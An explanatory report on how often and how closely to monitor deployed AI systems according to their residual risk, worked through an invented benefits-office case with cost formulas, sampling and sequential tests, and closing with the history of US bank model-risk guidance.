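# Monitoring and Measuring the Impacts of Deployed AI Systems in Proportion to Residual Risk

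## What monitoring, measurement and residual risk mean

Monitoring a deployed AI system means collecting information about how the system behaves and what happens to the people it affects. Developers test most systems before release, but they do so under controlled conditions and on selected data, and conditions change afterwards. For example, users may make requests that nobody tested, or a supplier may alter a data feed. Developers, users and researchers broadly agree that deployed systems should be monitored, but they agree much less on how often to check, what to measure, and how much both should depend on how dangerous the system is.

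In an invented example, a city benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month for a housing allowance. It buys software that reads each application with its supporting documents and recommends approval or refusal. The company that developed the software is the *provider*, and the office that uses it is the *deployer*. The provider can see error logs from every city that uses the software, while the deployer sees the applicants. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split for AI incidents generally, where signs of harm are spread across several organisations and none can see them all.

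The software can err by recommending money for people who do not qualify or by refusing people who do. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts both as improper payments. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) includes underpayments in that category, where recipients did not get some or all of the money due to them. Wrongful refusals are the better example here because they are harder to see.

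### Risk before and after safeguards

Standards bodies define "risk" in two ways. As Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. The safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the first definition, missing a savings target is a risk for the benefits office. The second concerns harm to the applicants, and is more useful for deciding how closely to watch a system that can hurt them.

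Suppose the software recommends refusing 3,000 of the 10,000 applications, and 400 of those recommendations are wrong. If the office followed them all, 400 eligible households a month would lose the allowance. That number and the effect of the loss on each household make up the *inherent risk*, which is the likelihood and severity of harm from a system before accounting for safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers risk, such as human review, a filter, a usage limit or a fallback procedure. In this office, a caseworker reads every recommended refusal. The office assumes that caseworkers catch three in four of the wrong ones, which leaves 100 wrongful refusals a month. The *residual risk* is the likelihood and severity of harm that remain once safeguards are in place and working as assumed.

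The last three words of that definition matter because residual risk can rise even when the software stays the same. Suppose caseloads rise, or caseworkers come to trust the software after months of seeing it get things right, and they now catch only half of the errors. The residual risk has doubled, to 200 wrongful refusals a month, and no test of the software alone would detect the difference. The problem is worse for safeguards that are assumed to catch more errors. Had the office assumed that review caught 95% of errors, a drop to 90% would also have doubled the residual risk, from 20 households to 40, and a drop of five percentage points is much easier to miss than one of 25.

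Safeguards can also reduce the severity of harm. A fast appeal with back payment shortens the time a wrongly refused household goes without money, though it doesn't prevent the refusal. GAO lists insurance among the ways a manager can respond to a risk. Insurance against lawsuits is sensible for an agency's finances, but it makes wrongful refusals neither less likely nor less severe for the household. Ziosi and colleagues leave risk transfer out of their idea of mitigation because it does not itself reduce harm.

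Under GAO's procedure, an organisation compares the residual risk with the level it has decided it can tolerate, revises the safeguards if the risk is too high, and then uses performance measures to find out whether the safeguards work. GAO also warns that existing controls may stop working when conditions change. A residual risk figure is therefore a prediction about how both the software and tired people with a queue of files will perform, and the office needs a way to check whether it still holds.

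### Watching and measuring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any type of measurement, potentially continuous. That broad definition suits a survey of the field, but for someone running a system it helps to split the term in two, because it covers two activities used to answer different questions.

*Continuous monitoring* is the ongoing collection of signals from a system in use, frequent enough to act on before much harm builds up. The term has a longer history in computer security, where a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2011) defined "continuous" as checking often enough to support risk-based security decisions, rather than without pause. By that reasoning, a daily count can be enough when harm takes weeks to build up, but even an hourly count can be too infrequent when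 harm builds up in minutes.

*Periodic measurement* is a study of a system's effects at set intervals, with a defined sample, metric and comparison. For government programmes, GAO similarly distinguishes ongoing monitoring built into daily operations from separate evaluations done from time to time. It adds that the evaluations can show whether the monitoring is effective.

Suppose the provider installs an update one morning, and the new version misreads a common type of payslip. Caseworkers approve the resulting refusals with little scrutiny, and applicants see them in their online accounts. By mid-afternoon the complaint line, which normally receives 30 calls a day, has received 90. The office can withdraw the update that evening, but it cannot tell from the calls how many households were wrongly refused, because some callers are mistaken about their eligibility and many people with valid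 complaints never call.

The office needs a study to get that number. Every six months, senior caseworkers draw a random sample of refused applications, decide each one again without seeing the original recommendation, and compare the share of wrong refusals with the share in the previous sample. In the earlier example, less careful human review would raise wrong decisions from about 4% of final refusals to about 7%. A study like this could detect that change, but it would not help on the Tuesday.

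Complaint counts are a poor substitute for the sample. A participant in a workshop held by Rao and colleagues said that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, or answer only when they are unhappy. But an operator who relied on automated signals alone would miss many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That percentage does not carry over to housing allowances, which are very different from cloud outages, but automated monitoring probably misses problems there too.

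Ordinary IT monitoring can miss silent failures, in which a system stays online and returns technically valid responses while its accuracy or fairness gets worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes these failures. One common cause is *drift*, a change over time in a system's inputs, users or accuracy compared with the conditions in which its developers tested it. For example, the allowance software might have learned from applicants with one employer and a monthly payslip. If a recession then pushed thousands of people into delivery work with irregular pay, the software's recommendations would get steadily worse even though the servers were running perfectly.

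A *leading indicator* is a signal that tends to change before harm occurs or can be counted. One plausible example is the time a caseworker spends on each recommended refusal. If the median falls from six minutes to one, review has probably become a formality, and the office can learn this months before the next sample. But staff may have become quicker, so the office should occasionally check whether short reviews go with missed errors.

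A metric is useful only if someone has to respond to it. A *threshold* is a value of a metric at which a named person must take a stated action. For example, if median review time drops below three minutes in any week, the head of casework re-reads fifty refusals by the following Friday. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that it is often unclear what anyone should do after finding an anomaly. If thresholds are too tight, however, staff learn to ignore the alarms. Sidhu and colleagues recommend counting false alarms and missed cases, and recalibrating thresholds at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after a major change to the system.

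### The calendar and the trigger

*Cadence* is how often a check or measurement takes place. A *trigger* is an event, such as a model update or an incident, that requires a check outside the normal schedule. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a hospital example that uses both. Every week or month, senior clinicians and safety teams review signals such as false alarms and clinicians' overrides. They also hold a review whenever there is an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a system update.

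The benefits office needs both scheduled reviews and triggers. If it reviews the software only every January and the provider replaces the model in February, the office could spend eleven months relying on evidence about a product it no longer uses. A trigger would prompt a review when the model is replaced. But triggers depend on somebody noticing an event, and drift often happens without one. The shift towards irregular pay happens one applicant at a time, so only a scheduled check is likely to find it.

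Some triggers are also known in advance. If the city council votes in the autumn to change the eligibility rules from April, the office has months to assess how the change will affect the software's accuracy and the caseworkers' ability to catch errors. GAO tells managers to finish assessing such risks, and revising their controls if necessary, before they make a significant change.

### How narrow a metric, and what kind of harm

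*Measurement specificity* is how narrowly a metric fits a particular harm, group of people or setting. For example, "wrongful refusals among applicants whose documents arrive in translation" is much more specific than "accuracy across all applications". A less specific metric can hide a lot of harm. If those applicants make up 5% of the total, and the software's error rate for them triples from 4% to 12% while everyone else's stays at 4%, the overall error rate rises only from 4.0% to 4.4%, which looks like noise. Naveed and colleagues point to the same pattern, in which a model's accuracy looks stable while results for a protected group get worse.

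Measuring every group separately creates two problems. Small groups supply few cases, so the office needs larger samples or longer waits before it can tell a real change from chance. The office must also record who is a refugee to learn whether the software treats refugees worse. But Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less personal data can leave too little detail to trace what went wrong. Narrow metrics are justified despite these problems where there is a specific reason to expect harm, but measuring everything finely will mostly produce small samples and sensitive databases.

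The office needs to know more than how much risk remains, because two risks with the same expected harm can require quite different checks. GAO asks managers to weigh the size, pace and duration of a risk's impact, as well as the risk's likelihood and nature.

How the office should monitor a harm depends partly on how often it occurs. Wrongful refusals happen every day, so the office can count them. A leak of the address of an applicant who is hiding from a violent partner might happen once in ten years. The office would expect a year without leaks if its access controls were good, and very likely even if they were bad. For leaks, it makes more sense to collect near misses and to test the safeguard directly, by checking who opened which files and whether the block on access works in a drill. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no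 widely adopted equivalent for AI.

How quickly an impact develops determines how much time there is to respond. The payslip fault does its damage within hours, so it needs an alarm. The drift in applicants' working patterns takes a year, and detecting it requires comparing repeated samples with a fixed baseline.

Harms also differ in how visible they are. A household knows that the office refused it but often does not know that the refusal was wrong, and a family that gave up halfway through the form never enters the data. According to Sidhu and colleagues, harms without a clear onset may take longer to detect, and some diffuse harms may come to light only through reports from the people affected. But the people with the least visible injuries are the least likely to know they have anything to report, so somebody has to look for these harms, for instance by surveying people who started an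 application and never finished it.

Finally, some harm cannot be reversed. Back payment can make up for a missed month of allowance, but it does not undo an eviction. When harm is permanent, a study afterwards can only measure the damage, so more of the effort should go into leading indicators and checks before a decision takes effect. A hundred wrongful refusals a month would need much closer monitoring if the allowance paid the rent than if it were a small annual rebate.

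### What NIST found practitioners asking

The study by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, is the most direct attempt so far to map what people in the field know about monitoring deployed AI systems. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted a set of monitoring categories from 23 papers, then held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal experts, another had 26 experts from universities, industry and civil society, and the third had 157 attendees. These figures add up to 216, although Rao and colleagues also give a total of over 250. Meanwhile, the literature review grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, using notes because nobody recorded the sessions.

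So the study records what practitioners and researchers find difficult. It did not test any monitoring method, and the number of remarks on a topic partly reflects who attended. It also focuses on generative AI, though Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of AI. Despite these limits, the six categories are a useful checklist and fit the benefits office well enough.

| NIST category | What the benefits office would want to know |
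|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the software still tell eligible applicants from ineligible ones? |
| Operational | Is it available, and do applications get through without delays? |
| Human factors | Do caseworkers understand the recommendations, and do they ever disagree? |
| Security | Can someone get a forged document past it? |
| Compliance | Do decisions meet the legal deadlines and the duty to give reasons? |
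| Large-scale impacts | Are eligible families across the city better or worse off? |

Rao and colleagues sort the difficulties into gaps, which are areas that have had too little attention, and barriers, which are known obstacles. One barrier is the lack of ground truth, a trustworthy record of the right answers to compare with the system's answers. In live use, such records are often late, expensive or unavailable. At the benefits office, wrong refusals are harder to detect than wrong approvals. A later audit may find a wrong approval, but if someone is wrongly refused and does not appeal, nobody establishes the right answer, and the error looks like a correct decision in the files. The six-monthly study therefore has to re-decide cases from scratch. Other barriers include detecting drift and the overhead of tracking performance over long periods, and the gaps include a lack of agreed baselines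 and thresholds for judging deviations.

The weakest area is probably the last row of the table, where Rao and colleagues list two gaps: metrics for beneficial effects on people, and ways of capturing large-scale impacts in incident logs. An incident log records individual events, so it has no natural place for a harm that is, in a phrase they quote from earlier research, "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". For example, the office would have no incident to log if the new form discouraged one eligible family in fifty from applying.

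The study also lists questions on which the field has not reached consensus. One is how often to monitor, and a participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others are whether to monitor on a fixed schedule, in response to events, or both, and whether monitoring should follow the level of risk or be tailored by operators to the use.

The idea that monitoring should, in principle, be proportionate to risk has considerable support. GAO tells managers that the scope and frequency of evaluations depend primarily on the assessment of risks and on related factors such as the results of ongoing monitoring and the rate of change. Sidhu and colleagues recommend more frequent and more detailed monitoring for systems with higher risk. It seems possible to consider both risk level and use when planning monitoring. The level of residual risk helps determine how much effort to spend on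 checking, and the type of harm, which depends on the use, helps determine where to direct that effort.

The practice is much less settled. The office may know that higher risk calls for more frequent checks and still not know whether 100 wrongful refusals a month justify a sample every six months or every six weeks. Research offers little guidance. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation of it, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

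The principle is also circular, because the office is supposed to set its checks by the residual risk but learns the residual risk largely from those checks. An office that assumes its caseworkers catch 95% of errors will calculate a low residual risk, schedule few measurements, and so collect little evidence that could prove the assumption wrong. The sensible solution is to assume at first that an untested safeguard reduces risk only a little, check often, and lengthen the interval between checks as good results come in. GAO similarly suggests more frequent evaluations for new programmes set up in a hurry and for programmes that have changed substantially. How far the office can safely lengthen the interval depends on how fast harm accumulates and how many cases it takes to detect a change, both of which the office can calculate.

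## A worked example of setting the interval between checks

In this invented example, a county office receives 2,000 benefit applications a month and uses software that recommends approving or refusing each one. Normally the software wrongly recommends refusal for 2% of applicants, or 40 households a month. Occasionally it develops a fault, perhaps because a supplier changes a data format. A fault doubles the error rate to 4%, which adds 40 wrongful refusals a month until somebody finds it. The office estimates the damage from each wrongful refusal at about $4,200, counting lost payments, late fees and the work of correcting the file. Without safeguards, an unnoticed fault therefore causes harm at a rate of about $2 million a year.

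The office expects one fault every two years, and a $5,000 check would find it. Weekly checks would cost $260,000 a year and nearly always find nothing wrong, while a check every five years could leave a fault undetected for years. The cheapest interval is between these two.

### Balancing the cost of checking against the cost of waiting

Call the interval between checks T, in years, and the cost of one check c. The office then spends c/T a year on checks. Faults arise at a rate of λ a year, and each does harm at a rate of h a year until a check finds it. A fault can start at any point between two checks, so on average it runs for half an interval and does harm worth hT/2. Together:

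cost per year ≈ c/T + λhT/2

A longer interval shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives:

T* = √(2c/λh)

With c = $5,000, λ = 0.5 and h = $2 million, T* is 0.1 year, or about five weeks. The office would pay $50,000 a year for ten checks and expect another $50,000 of harm from faults it had not yet found. These two amounts are always equal at the cheapest interval.

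Now suppose caseworkers read every recommended refusal before it goes out. The harm from an unnoticed fault falls as they catch a larger share of the wrong refusals.

| Wrong refusals that caseworkers catch | Harm from an unnoticed fault, per year | Cheapest interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 | 5 weeks |
| 75% | $500,000 | 10 weeks |
| 90% | $200,000 | 16 weeks |
| 99% | $20,000 | 1 year |

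Because of the square root, removing 99% of the harm lengthens the interval only tenfold. The interval also doesn't need to be exact. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total cost by 25%, so an office can check every calendar month instead of every five weeks at almost no extra cost.

Engineers face the same trade-off with equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) weighs the cost of inspecting and replacing parts against the expected downtime between a failure and the next inspection. If failures are rare and equally likely at any moment, that expected downtime is λT²/2 per interval, which is the basis of the formula above. More elaborate planning may not gain much. According to *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021), studies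 of single components found that inspecting at fixed intervals, or at a fixed threshold for the probability of failure, cost about as much as following fully optimised plans. The case for a simple rule is, if anything, stronger for AI systems, because how software faults arise is much less well understood than how structures decay.

### Where the formula stops working

The formula holds only if every check finds every fault. If a check finds a fault with probability p, and each attempt is independent, the average wait rises from T/2 to T(1/p − 1/2). The cheapest interval without human review then drops from 37 days to 30 at p = 80%, and to 21 at p = 50%. The problem is more serious if a check cannot detect a certain kind of fault at all, perhaps because it samples only applications written in English, since no interval is short enough to fix that.

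The product λT also has to be small, so that two faults rarely fall within one interval. At five weeks, the error in the harm estimate is under 2%. At one year, the formula overstates the harm by about 17% if overlapping faults do no extra damage. An exact calculation gives a best interval of about 1.2 years, but the difference in total cost is tiny.

The estimate of λ is a bigger source of error. An office that has seen one fault in two years can estimate the true rate only loosely, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.013 to 2.8 faults a year. Without human review, the matching check intervals run from seven and a half months down to about two weeks. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that incident counts can't be converted to rates without a record of exposure, such as miles driven or hours of use. Pooling fault records from every county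 that uses the same software would narrow the range, provided each county also reported how many applications it had processed.

Harm may not build up steadily either. Some faults do most of their damage on the first day, and no realistic schedule of checks would catch those in time. The $4,200 figure also may not capture the harm of a wrongful refusal. The formula treats one eviction and thirty late fees as equivalent if they add up to the same sum, and many people would reject that. The office can instead promise, for example, that no fault will run for more than a month, and use the formula to work out what keeping that promise would cost. If caseworkers catch 99% of wrong refusals, monthly checks bring the total cost to about $60,000 a year, compared with $10,000 for annual checks. Whether the promise is worth the extra $50,000 a year is a political decision.

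Finally, many faults arrive with updates rather than at random. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which covers fairness audits of provider-hosted language models, argues that audit evidence expires whenever the provider changes the model. It recommends fixing the model version where possible, recording which model answered each request, and treating a retirement notice or a changed model fingerprint as a reason for a new audit. It also recommends recording the audit's prompt and scoring rules, so that the office can tell a change in the model from a change in the measurement. The office should therefore run a new check after each update and restart the five-week interval from that check, because the formula covers only faults that arrive without an announced update.

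### How many cases a check needs

A $5,000 check must cover enough cases to detect a problem. Some problems are rare, such as the software attaching one applicant's bank details to another applicant's letter. If the true rate of such an event is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if the office examines n cases and finds none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the office needs 30,000 cases with no events, which is 15 months of applications. If one event occurs, it needs about 47,000 cases, or nearly two years of applications.

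Two other papers use the same arithmetic. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), on predictive models that stand in for laboratory tests, calculates that it takes about 300 audit rounds to show a failure rate of at most 1%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether people still understand research done by AI. It calculates that if a quarter of the audited work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 1%, the same chance would require 459 audits. When failures are rare, the proposal therefore uses risk cues, which are signs that a piece of work is more likely to fail.

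Where the sample comes from matters as much as its size. In one experiment in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, two models had almost identical error rates in a random audit, 24.7% and 25.2%. But on the candidates the workflow selected in use, one model never failed and the other failed every time. The office should therefore sample from the decisions it really makes. If it sends some applications down a fast track with no human review, a random sample of all applications could show a low error rate even if many fast-track decisions were wrong.

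Errors that happen every day are easier to count, but detecting a change in them still takes a lot of work. Suppose the office wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, using a standard two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. It needs about 1,140 labelled cases in each of the two periods it compares, and a senior caseworker has to label each one by working out the right answer from scratch. The office receives enough applications to do this, since 1,140 is a little over half a month's intake.

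A budget of $5,000 is realistic for reading logs and running test files, but probably too low for the check that the formula calls for. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) estimates that monitoring a set of forecasting models by hand takes 60 engineer hours a month and costs $3,883, or about $65 an hour. At that rate, $5,000 buys 77 hours, or about four minutes for each of 1,140 cases. If deciding a case properly takes 15 minutes, the check costs about $18,500, and the cheapest interval without human review lengthens from five weeks to ten.

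Changes in small groups are even harder to detect. If 5% of applicants submit translated documents, the office sees 100 of them a month and needs nearly a year to collect 1,140 cases. Comparing one full period with the next would take almost two years. In five weeks the office would see about 120 such applicants, enough to detect a rise from 2% to roughly 11% but nothing much smaller. If the office already knows from long, reliable records that the normal rate is 2%, it needs only about 480 new cases, which take five months to collect. It could also label every case in the small group and fewer elsewhere. But even if it checks at the interval the formula gives, the office will not know every five weeks how this group is faring.

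### False alarms from repeated tests

An office that wants results sooner might run the test every month. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, so the chance of at least one in a year of twelve independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly tests it is 93%, and staff stop investigating after a few false alarms.

The traditional remedy is to make each test stricter. Dividing the 5% by twelve keeps the yearly false-alarm rate below 5%, but raises the required sample from 1,140 cases to about 2,000, which is every application the office receives in a month. The office must also fix the number of tests in advance. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen beforehand, so they fail when someone looks at the data continuously and stops when the result seems interesting.

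*Sequential* tests add up evidence case by case, and an *anytime-valid* test keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often anyone checks the results. Such a test can be thought of as a bet. The office starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is still 2%. Each labelled error doubles its money, and each correct recommendation reduces it by about 2%. If the rate is still 2%, these odds are fair, so the office cannot expect to profit, and the chance that its money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The office raises the alarm if it does reach $20. The running total is called an *e-value*, and the 1-in-20 limit follows from Ville's inequality. If the error rate is 4% from the start, the money reaches $20 after roughly 400 labelled cases on average.

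*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that switching to e-values requires no change to the metric being tested. An office watching several language groups at once could also average the groups' e-values into one valid test without correcting for multiple comparisons.

The bet is slow to detect a fault that starts late. If the software runs well for 1,000 labelled cases before the fault, the office will have lost nearly all its money and will need almost 1,200 more cases to reach $20. Practical methods therefore restart the bet at intervals or run many bets with different starting dates. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarts in a monthly monitor for loan-risk models. It also takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests only whether they fall on the loans the model rated as risky, so a recession that raises defaults everywhere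 does not by itself cause an alarm. A benefits office could use the same idea when a wave of ineligible applicants arrives.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) established much of the approach for deployed models. Its tests ignore changes in the data that leave performance intact. They work even when the correct answers arrive late, but they still need those answers, which are expensive to obtain.

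*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces that expense. In the office, a second AI model would judge a large number of applications, and senior caseworkers would re-decide a few of them. The office would use the disagreements between the model and the caseworkers on those few to correct the model's estimate of the error rate. The method then computes a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began and sounds an alarm when that bound exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee does not depend on the quality of the second model.

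The new method raised the alarm only a little sooner than the method that used true labels alone. At each step the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. In an image-recognition test, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760, against 800 with true labels alone, and a method without any labels never raised it. In a question-answering test, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the new method and 530 with true labels alone. By default, these tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high. The method also tracks the average error rate since the start, so a long period of low error delays the alarm. After a year at 2%, an error rate of 4% takes another year to pull the average up to 3%. The office would do better to restart the average periodically, although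 each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

An office with no labels would have no way to find out whether the assumptions behind a label-free monitor held. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents such a monitor, based on disagreement between models, and reports useful results on medical and image data. The monitor's guarantees depend on assumptions, and its detection rates varied between runs. Zhang and colleagues consider the assumptions behind label-free methods difficult to validate.

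*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against trusting any of these guarantees blindly. On real streams of forecasts, a family of sequential change detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested. The mathematics was sound, but the data did not meet its conditions. Applications to a benefits office would probably fail to meet them in similar ways. For example, when a factory closes, 200 people with the same unusual payslip may apply in one week, and errors in their cases would cluster. The paper recommends reporting how often a monitor fires on clean data alongside any claim about its guarantee. The office can measure this by running the monitor on data from a past year in which it knows nothing went wrong.

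Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, go further and propose a model that continually estimates separate risks from a system's data, hardware and software, then adjusts the system in response. According to one of their theorems, when nothing is wrong, a risk rating will cross its threshold at most 6.8% of the time if the threshold is two standard deviations above the normal level, and at most 0.6% of the time if it is three. A higher threshold also delays the detection of real problems, and another theorem bounds that delay. But the second bound applies only if the size of the change is known from the moment it happens, and monitoring is mostly meant to discover that information. The paper's medical example is invented, and Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested the framework experimentally. The paper carefully describes what such a system would need, but it does not yet justify any particular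 interval between checks.

### When the safeguard is what fails

The annual interval in the table assumes that caseworkers catch 99% of wrong refusals. If they stop doing so, the low risk rating and the annual check both stay in place. This circularity is the main objection to scaling checks by residual risk, and it is a serious one. Without effective review, faults and annual checks together cost the office an expected $505,000 a year, five times the cost of the right interval for that case.

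Review also catches the 40 wrong refusals a month that the software makes when it is working normally. If review lapses, those go out too, and they alone do nearly $2 million of harm a year.

Measuring final decisions will reveal the problem only slowly, because good safeguards make harm rare. With review at 99%, wrongful refusals make up 0.02% of applications. To detect a doubling to 0.04%, the office would need about 118,000 labelled cases in each period, or nearly five years of applications. The office therefore needs to test the software's recommendations before review and test the review separately.

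It can test the review with a drill. Staff place 50 applications with known wrong refusals in the ordinary queue and count how many the caseworkers catch. Caseworkers who still catch 99% of wrong refusals will miss three or more in 1.4% of drills, while those who have slipped to 90% will miss three or more in 89% of drills. If a drill costs $500, review lapses once every two years, and the harm from a lapse is nearly $2 million, the same formula gives about twelve days as the cheapest interval between drills.

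So the office should check the software once a year and test the caseworkers with a drill every twelve days. The drills cost about $16,000 a year, three times as much as the yearly software check they justify. Together they cost about $21,000, well below the $50,000 a year for checking the software every five weeks, as the office would if nobody reviewed the software's work. The office would have to deal with false alarms from time to time, since 30 drills a year at 1.4% each give a 34% chance of at least one. It would also need new drill files that caseworkers could not recognise. Even so, checks on a safeguard should be in proportion to the harm it prevents, which depends on the inherent risk.

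Pan and colleagues similarly argue that controls support a claim of reliability only when records show how the system operated and whether each control worked. By that standard, the office cannot assume at the start that caseworkers catch 99% of errors. Applying the rule of three again, caseworkers would have to catch all of 300 known errors to show that they miss fewer than 1%. That would take six drills without a miss, or about ten weeks, and until then the office should use the shorter intervals in the table.

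*CENTRY* shows that, in general, the probability that true risk exceeds its limit is at most the sum of two probabilities: that the rating exceeds its threshold, and that the true risk is too high while the rating looks acceptable. Suppose an office keeps its rating in the acceptable range 99% of the time but faces a 10% chance that review has lapsed unnoticed. The theorem then guarantees only that the probability of exceeding the limit is no more than 11%. The office can reduce the 10% only with evidence about the review, not with better-looking ratings.

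Starting with short intervals can lead to unnecessary checks. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) identifies a similar problem in a related setting, where scarce data make the upper bound on risk so loose that it can trigger emergency measures even when the actual risk is at a safe level. A few unnecessary checks seem acceptable for a safeguard that holds back $2 million a year.

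Little research addresses how much of this testing is enough. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers companies that release changes to language-model products based on test scores and audit a share of the releases with live experiments. In its simulations, auditing 40% of releases detected a breakdown in the link between scores and real outcomes in 96% of runs, at a median of 3.5 periods after the breakdown began. The paper leaves open what share is best to audit, and the answer for caseworkers could be quite different.

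### Whether a composite score can set the interval

Many organisations would rather give each system a risk score and look up the interval in a table. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, offer one of the more detailed scores for AI systems. They sorted over 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, into 29 types of vulnerability. Each type receives a likelihood (L) and an impact (I) from 0 to 5. With their default setting, the framework converts the two into U = 1 − e^(−3LI/25), a number between 0 and 1 that rises steeply at first and then flattens. The final score is a weighted sum:

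score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

Here C is the sensitivity of the setting, G is the level of regulation, T is technical exposure (not the interval in the earlier formula), E is public exposure and R is residual risk. A score of 0.70 to 0.84 is high and calls for continuous monitoring and internal audits under this scheme. A score of 0.50 to 0.69 is moderate.

Residual risk hardly affects the score. Its default range for general-purpose systems is 0.4 to 0.7, and its weight is 0.15, so it moves the score by at most 0.045. For the benefits office, we take C = 0.80, G = 0.95, T = 0.70 and E = 0.85 from the published bands for public-sector and high-risk systems, with L = 3 and I = 4. The score is then 0.74 with the best safeguards and 0.79 with the worst, both in the high tier. If caseworkers prevent 99% of the harm, the cheapest interval between checks lengthens from five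 weeks to a year, but the office stays in the same tier.

The other terms also keep scores within a narrow range. With the default values for a general-purpose chatbot, a vulnerability with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.438, and the worst possible combination of likelihood and impact scores 0.770. Muhammad and colleagues also contradict themselves about residual risk, R. They define a high R as weak safeguards, but several times in discussing their simulations they describe a low R as weak safeguards that raise the score. Under their formula, lowering R can only reduce the score.

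The likelihood figures are a bigger problem because they come from how often each type of incident appears in the database, with no record of how many systems were in use. Pan and colleagues warn against treating such counts as rates. Overtrust caused by a system's interface has only two recorded incidents, so it gets a likelihood of zero and ties for the lowest score of all 29 types. But overtrust would lead caseworkers to accept wrong refusals, and people who trust a system too much are unlikely to file incident reports about it.

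The framework also runs simulations to show uncertainty, drawing each input from a range around its assumed value. In the main demonstration, R varies around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The resulting scores cluster tightly, but the draws almost never include a safeguard that has stopped working altogether.

A score like this may still help an organisation with 200 AI systems decide which to examine first. It cannot justify a particular interval between checks, because the interval formula needs quantities with units. If λh falls by a factor of four, the interval doubles, but the office cannot calculate a new interval from a fall in the score from 0.8 to 0.4. Nor does the score support a rule that "high" means monthly checks and "moderate" means quarterly ones. The office would still have to estimate how often faults arise, how much harm they do and what a check costs.

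## Bank models in the United States

Long before most organisations had AI systems to monitor, banks were checking their more important statistical models more closely. A large bank uses models to decide who gets a credit card, value its investments and estimate how much capital it needs, and it cannot examine them all equally closely. US supervisors have mostly asked each bank to judge which models matter most and to check those more thoroughly, rather than using a formula or composite score to set how often each model is checked.

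### How banks came to grade their models

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance in 1997 on examining credit-scoring models and in 2000 on validating models. The 2008 financial crisis made the subject more urgent. According to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a crisis, and too few independent people had challenged the results.

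In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance, usually called SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. That letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. For example, an accurate model of mortgage borrowers can still mislead a bank that misuses it to assess car loans.

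The agencies based the grading on *materiality*, roughly how much the bank depends on a model. They expected the most rigorous controls where a model materially affected business decisions and its failure would be particularly harmful to the bank's finances. A bank could do less if it used few models and they had little effect on its finances.

### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. The full text, in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), calls for banks to monitor a model from the day they start using it, at a frequency suited to the nature of the model, the availability of new data or methods, and the size of the risk. Banks should also review every model at least once a year to determine whether it works as intended and whether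 the existing checks are sufficient. The agencies considered it good practice to repeat the full validation "at some fixed interval" but did not specify the interval.

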